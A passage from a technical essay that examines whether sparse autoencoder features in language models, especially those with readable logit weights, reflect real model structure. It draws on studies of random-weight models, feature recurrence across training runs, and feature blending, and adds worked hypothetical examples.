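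Differences between averages would be harder baselines to beat, as would principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. A fair test would be to compute logit weights for all of these in one model, mix the resulting token lists with those of learned features, and give them to a judge who doesn't know which is which. If the average for scientific prose minus the average for everything else scored as well as a learned feature, readability wouldn't distinguish the autoencoder's directions. It is harder to guess how principal components would score. One that separates computer code from prose might slightly raise the logits of thousands of tokens and slightly lower those of thousands of others, which a list of ten tokens would barely show.

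A feature can also be connected to the output without being useful. For example, the feature for French word endings has readable top tokens, but promoting them makes the model's predictions worse.

### Does the pattern come from training?

Bricken and colleagues also trained an autoencoder on the version of their model with shuffled weights, which has lost everything it learned, to find out how much structure comes from the text alone.

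Many features of the shuffled model fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code or mathematical typesetting, and the researchers couldn't find interpretations of these that made much sense. When Claude explained features and then predicted their activations on new text, the shuffled model's features had a higher median score than the trained model's. A feature that fires only on "file" is very easy to explain and predict. Among features that fired on more than one token, the trained model's scored higher, and the shuffled model's did about as well as ordinary neurons.

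Judged by logit weights, the trained model came out ahead of the shuffled model, as it should. Claude typically recognised promoted tokens better than chance only for the trained model. The human rater also scored the trained model higher, partly because the shuffled model's features got no points for their promoted tokens.

But the shuffled model could hardly have passed this test, because the shuffling also scrambled its unembedding. Bricken and colleagues call the result unsurprising. The control shows that readable logit weights need a trained unembedding, but not whether they also need trained layers below it. A better control would randomise those layers and keep the trained unembedding.

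Such models exist. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on the residual stream of the Pythia models, a public family with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used five versions of each model:

| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Every weight, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix preserved |
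| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Every weight except the token embeddings and the unembedding |
| Step 0 | Every weight, as it was before training began |
| Control | The input vector of each token, drawn afresh every time the token occurs |

For 100 random features from each autoencoder, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 wrote an explanation from the texts that activate the feature. It then used the explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in other texts were the ones that activate the feature. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed close to chance. For the smallest models, the random versions did worse relative to the trained ones.

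Heap and colleagues consider this consistent with the 2023 study, which they say found that automated scores distinguish trained from random one-layer models. The scores did so in the logit test, but in the activation test the shuffled model had the higher median score.

Random layers can produce explainable features because they still treat a given word consistently. One feature at layer 24 of the largest model, whose layers all have random weights, fires on the word "tasks". Another fires on "lat", whether it comes from "latimes", "superlativeness" or the surname "Dovlatov". The control gives a word a new vector each time it appears, which removes this consistency, and the scores drop sharply.

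Heap and colleagues did find a measure that distinguishes trained models from random ones. They calculated the entropy of the tokens that activate each feature, which is low if the feature fires on only one or two different tokens. In trained models, the entropy rose with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random versions, it was generally lower and didn't rise in the same way. So they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing special in trained models.

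All of these interpretability scores measure how well an explanation predicts where a feature fires, so they would stay the same if someone replaced the unembedding with noise. Logit weights should do better at separating trained from random layers, as the "tasks" feature illustrates. To promote words that often follow "tasks", such as "completed" or "assigned", the model has to turn the vector for "tasks" into one that the unembedding maps to those words. Layers with random weights haven't been trained to do this. They can keep "tasks" distinct from other words, which is enough for a feature that detects it, but the direction they produce should promote a more or less random selection of tokens.

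Even some random directions have themed lists, so a test of this prediction has to compare the features' rate of themed lists with the rate for random directions. Tied embeddings would also spoil the test, because a feature that detects "tasks" could then have "tasks" and "task" at the top of its list even in a model whose layers had learned nothing. The judge should therefore ask whether the promoted tokens could plausibly come next, as Claude did in the 2023 test, and not only whether they resemble each other.

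The random models also matter for the case for superposition. Heap and colleagues suggest that text may already have the structure that autoencoders look for, with many properties that are each rare. Suppose a model's input vectors are

**x** = D**z** + noise

where **z** is a long list of properties, nearly all of them zero, and D holds one direction for each. Multiplying by any matrix W gives WD**z** plus different noise, which is again a sum of a few directions from a long list. So a random layer can pass this structure on without having learned it, at least until the non-linear steps are taken into account. In toy experiments, the structure often survived those steps too, and random networks sometimes even seemed to strengthen it. Heap and colleagues leave open which of these effects explains their results.

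Bricken and colleagues cited the number of interpretable features as evidence for superposition. That evidence looks weaker if an autoencoder can also find many explainable features in an untrained model. Sensible logit weights are less vulnerable to this objection, because they depend on weights that only training can have arranged.

### Would another autoencoder find the same feature?

If a feature belongs to the model, an autoencoder that starts from different random weights should find it too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their initial weights differed.

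They then paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other to maximize the average similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. The two dictionaries shared only 42% of their features. For a dictionary with about 131,000 features from Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

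Overlap depends on the autoencoder's design and training. Larger dictionaries had less overlap, and longer training increased it. Autoencoders that penalise the sum of the activations, as Anthropic's did, were more consistent than the newer TopK type, which allows only a fixed number of features to be active at once. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found more than 90% overlap, but with smaller dictionaries of the older type. Public collections can also make features look more consistent than they are if their autoencoders started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind researchers that this was true of all the autoencoders in Gemma Scope, a widely used collection for the Gemma 2 models.

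Readability doesn't reliably identify the features that recur. Shared features had better explanations on average, but many unshared ones also had good explanations. For example, one feature fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1, but its partner in the other dictionary was almost unrelated, with a similarity of 0.10. The explanation scores are for the inputs that features fire on, so they don't directly show how often unshared features have readable logit weights. But there is no obvious reason why the tokens a feature promotes would form a group only if the feature recurs.

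Bricken and colleagues had a more encouraging result. Between their two separately trained one-layer models, the median activation correlation was 0.72 for matched features and 0.46 for matched neurons. The two studies' figures can't be compared directly, though. This test is harder because the models differed as well as the autoencoders, but easier because two features can fire on much the same text without having the same direction, and several features in one dictionary can have the same best match in the other.

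Later work suggests that the features that don't recur matter less to the model. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For each feature in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's own. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of them. Most features recurred in either nearly every run or almost none.

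They called a feature stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. To compare their importance, they removed some stable features from the reconstruction and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. They then removed four times as many unstable features, because these are less active. This still worsened the predictions much less than removing the stable ones.

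Stable and unstable features also fire on different kinds of text. Automatic explanations of unstable features often mentioned fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% for stable features. This is a reason to be cautious about treating readable logit weights as a sign of stability. If the tokens an unstable feature promotes are also spelled alike, they will be easy to describe, and the feature may well pass a test that gives high scores for similar spelling.

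Gerasimov and colleagues argue that unstable features aren't simply noise. The directions differ from run to run, but together they cover much the same part of the space, so different autoencoders seem to divide up one region in different ways. Some of this overlap is to be expected, though, because the region is large. By the researchers' measure of effective dimension, the unstable features of a single dictionary take up roughly 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones.

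An invented example shows why readable logit weights can't settle which division is right. Suppose one autoencoder learns two perpendicular directions, **u**, which promotes words about cats, and **v**, which promotes words about dogs. A second autoencoder learns two others from the same plane:

- (**u** + **v**)/√2, which promotes words about both animals
- (**u** − **v**)/√2, which promotes words about cats and suppresses words about dogs

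The top tokens of all four make sense. A reader might label the second pair "pets" and "cats, not dogs" and accept either dictionary. Both pairs can also rebuild any point in the plane, although one would usually need fewer active features on real text.

The example also shows that the usual threshold of 0.7 is lenient. The cosine similarity between **u** and each feature in the second pair is 1/√2, or about 0.707, so both features in each dictionary would have a match in the other, even though the second pair is the first rotated by 45 degrees. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a similarity of 0.7 is far too high to arise by chance, but two features that pass the threshold may still promote noticeably different tokens.

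Features recur more often across training runs when the autoencoders are trained on more data, but only up to a point. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. In Gemma-2-2B, the share of features with a strict match in the larger run rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. The autoencoders trained on the smaller samples reconstructed activations almost as well as the one from the full run. Scores for automatic explanations didn't consistently improve with more data, and sometimes fell. So an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well and have explainable features while containing almost none of the features that a longer run would find.

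Ghosh and colleagues also prove what it would take for two runs to agree completely. The runs must have the same training objective and enough data, training must get close to the best solution, and all the best solutions must contain the same features. The last condition fails, however much data there is, if several different dictionaries are equally good, as they might be in the example of cats and dogs.

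Recurrence is also an imperfect test because, as Bricken and colleagues acknowledge, features that recur might still come from the autoencoder if it produces them consistently. In a comment published with their paper, Nanda suggests that the uninterpretable direction shared by his very rare features reflects something true about the model and not just the autoencoder, since it recurs with a different random start. But when he forced an autoencoder to avoid this direction, the rare features gathered around a new one. The training method therefore seems to produce such a cluster wherever it can, even if the model determines which direction comes first.

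### Is the feature one of the model's own units?

A feature could recur in every run and still be a blend, because training favours blends in every run. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes separately. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and shape, and need two of them to represent a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, and need only the blue-square feature. Training favours the nine combined features, although the model itself uses six separate ones.

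Leask and colleagues tested what larger dictionaries add by moving features from one autoencoder into another, a method they call stitching. They used eight autoencoders from the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. Adding a feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller one sometimes improved the reconstruction, which means the smaller dictionary had been missing something. In other cases the reconstruction got worse, because the smaller dictionary already represented the same information and adding the feature counted it twice. A feature of the second kind can instead replace its counterparts in the smaller dictionary.

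New and overlapping features were both common enough for the researchers to go from 768 features to 12,288 in stages, adding the new ones and swapping the overlapping ones. Reconstruction improved on average at each step, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. Some of the overlapping features resembled several features in the smaller dictionary, as "blue square" would resemble both "blue" and "square". Larger dictionaries therefore fill gaps but also create new blends, which makes it hard to say how large a dictionary should be.

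Bricken and colleagues were more hopeful. They conjectured that there is an ideal set of features, which an unlimited dictionary would contain and smaller dictionaries summarize more coarsely. They also noted that some versions of the theory may have no correct number of features. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether basic units exist, and recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing whichever suits the task.

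How much could logit weights contribute here? Because they are linear, one can work out when a blend would give itself away. Suppose *k* features have perpendicular directions of equal length, and each promotes its own small group of tokens with weights ten times the standard deviation of the hump. Adding the directions and scaling the sum back to the original length divides each group's weights by √*k*, while the hump stays about as wide as before:

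| Features in the blend | Weight of each group, in standard deviations of the hump |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 3.2 |

Chance alone can produce a weight of about 4.2 standard deviations, so a blend of five would still have all five groups at the top of its list, but a blend of ten would look mostly like noise. A reader would suspect a blend of five if the groups were unrelated, but would see a single theme if they were related, as in the Einstein feature.

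Readable logit weights are therefore good evidence that the autoencoder hasn't lumped unrelated meanings together in one feature. Ruling this out is a real achievement, because such mixtures make neurons hard to interpret. But a list of tokens can't expose blends of related things, and the preference for few active features should produce this kind of blend most often, since related properties tend to occur together.

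### Can a real feature have unreadable logit weights?

Even if an autoencoder recovered exactly the directions that a model uses, some of them might have logit weights that make no sense. This could happen even in a one-layer model, because a single direction can change the output in only a limited way.

The limitation affects features for properties that come in degrees. As a feature becomes more active, it pushes each logit further in the same direction and keeps the ratios between the changes fixed, but the right predictions may not change that way. Features that are simply on or off don't have this problem. If a certain HTML tag is always followed by one of three tokens in fixed proportions, one direction with the right three weights can produce those proportions.

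A hypothetical model completes weather reports with "mild", "warm" or "hot". The table gives the logit changes needed for the best predictions, measured relative to the logit of "mild".

| Weather described in the text | Change needed for "warm" | Change needed for "hot" |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | +2 | +1 |
| Hot | +1 | +2 |

A feature with a weight of 2 for "warm" and 1 for "hot" is exactly right for warm weather at an activation of 1. At an activation of 2, it adds 4 to "warm" and 2 to "hot", which makes "warm" 3 too high for hot weather. No other activation would work either, because this feature always raises "warm" by twice as much as "hot". The model could correct this with a second feature that fires only in hot weather and has a weight of −3 for "warm".

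Both features would be real by any reasonable standard, since the model uses them, training produced them, and neither is a blend. But the second doesn't promote any tokens, so its list of top tokens would come entirely from the hump. Its one meaningful weight would be negative, making "warm" less likely just after a description of hot weather. A researcher who saw only this feature would probably call it uninterpretable, because it makes sense only as a correction to the first. Gurnee and colleagues suspect something similar of neurons that suppress years, which may correct for other neurons that predict years too strongly.

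The example shows that such features are possible but doesn't show that they are common. The same model could have made identical predictions with one feature for warm weather and another for hot weather, using the weights in the two rows of the table, and both features would be readable. But as the relation between a property and the right predictions gets more complicated, the model needs more features to follow it, and each one corresponds less closely to something a person would name.

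This possibility also complicates the choice of a one-layer model. Bricken and colleagues expected a small model to have fewer true features, so a dictionary of manageable size might contain them all. But because their model has no later layers to reshape a feature's effect on the logits, it may need several features for a property that a deeper model could handle with one. Deeper models have other features with unreadable logit weights, such as those that work by steering attention.

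Ablation can reveal a correcting feature that isn't apparent from the list of top tokens. Removing the second weather feature would make "warm" too likely in reports of hot weather, and the model's predictions would get worse only there. Removing both features at once would show their combined effect, which neither feature's logit weights show alone. To look for such groups, a researcher could start with features that fire in the same places and have large weights of opposite sign on the same tokens.
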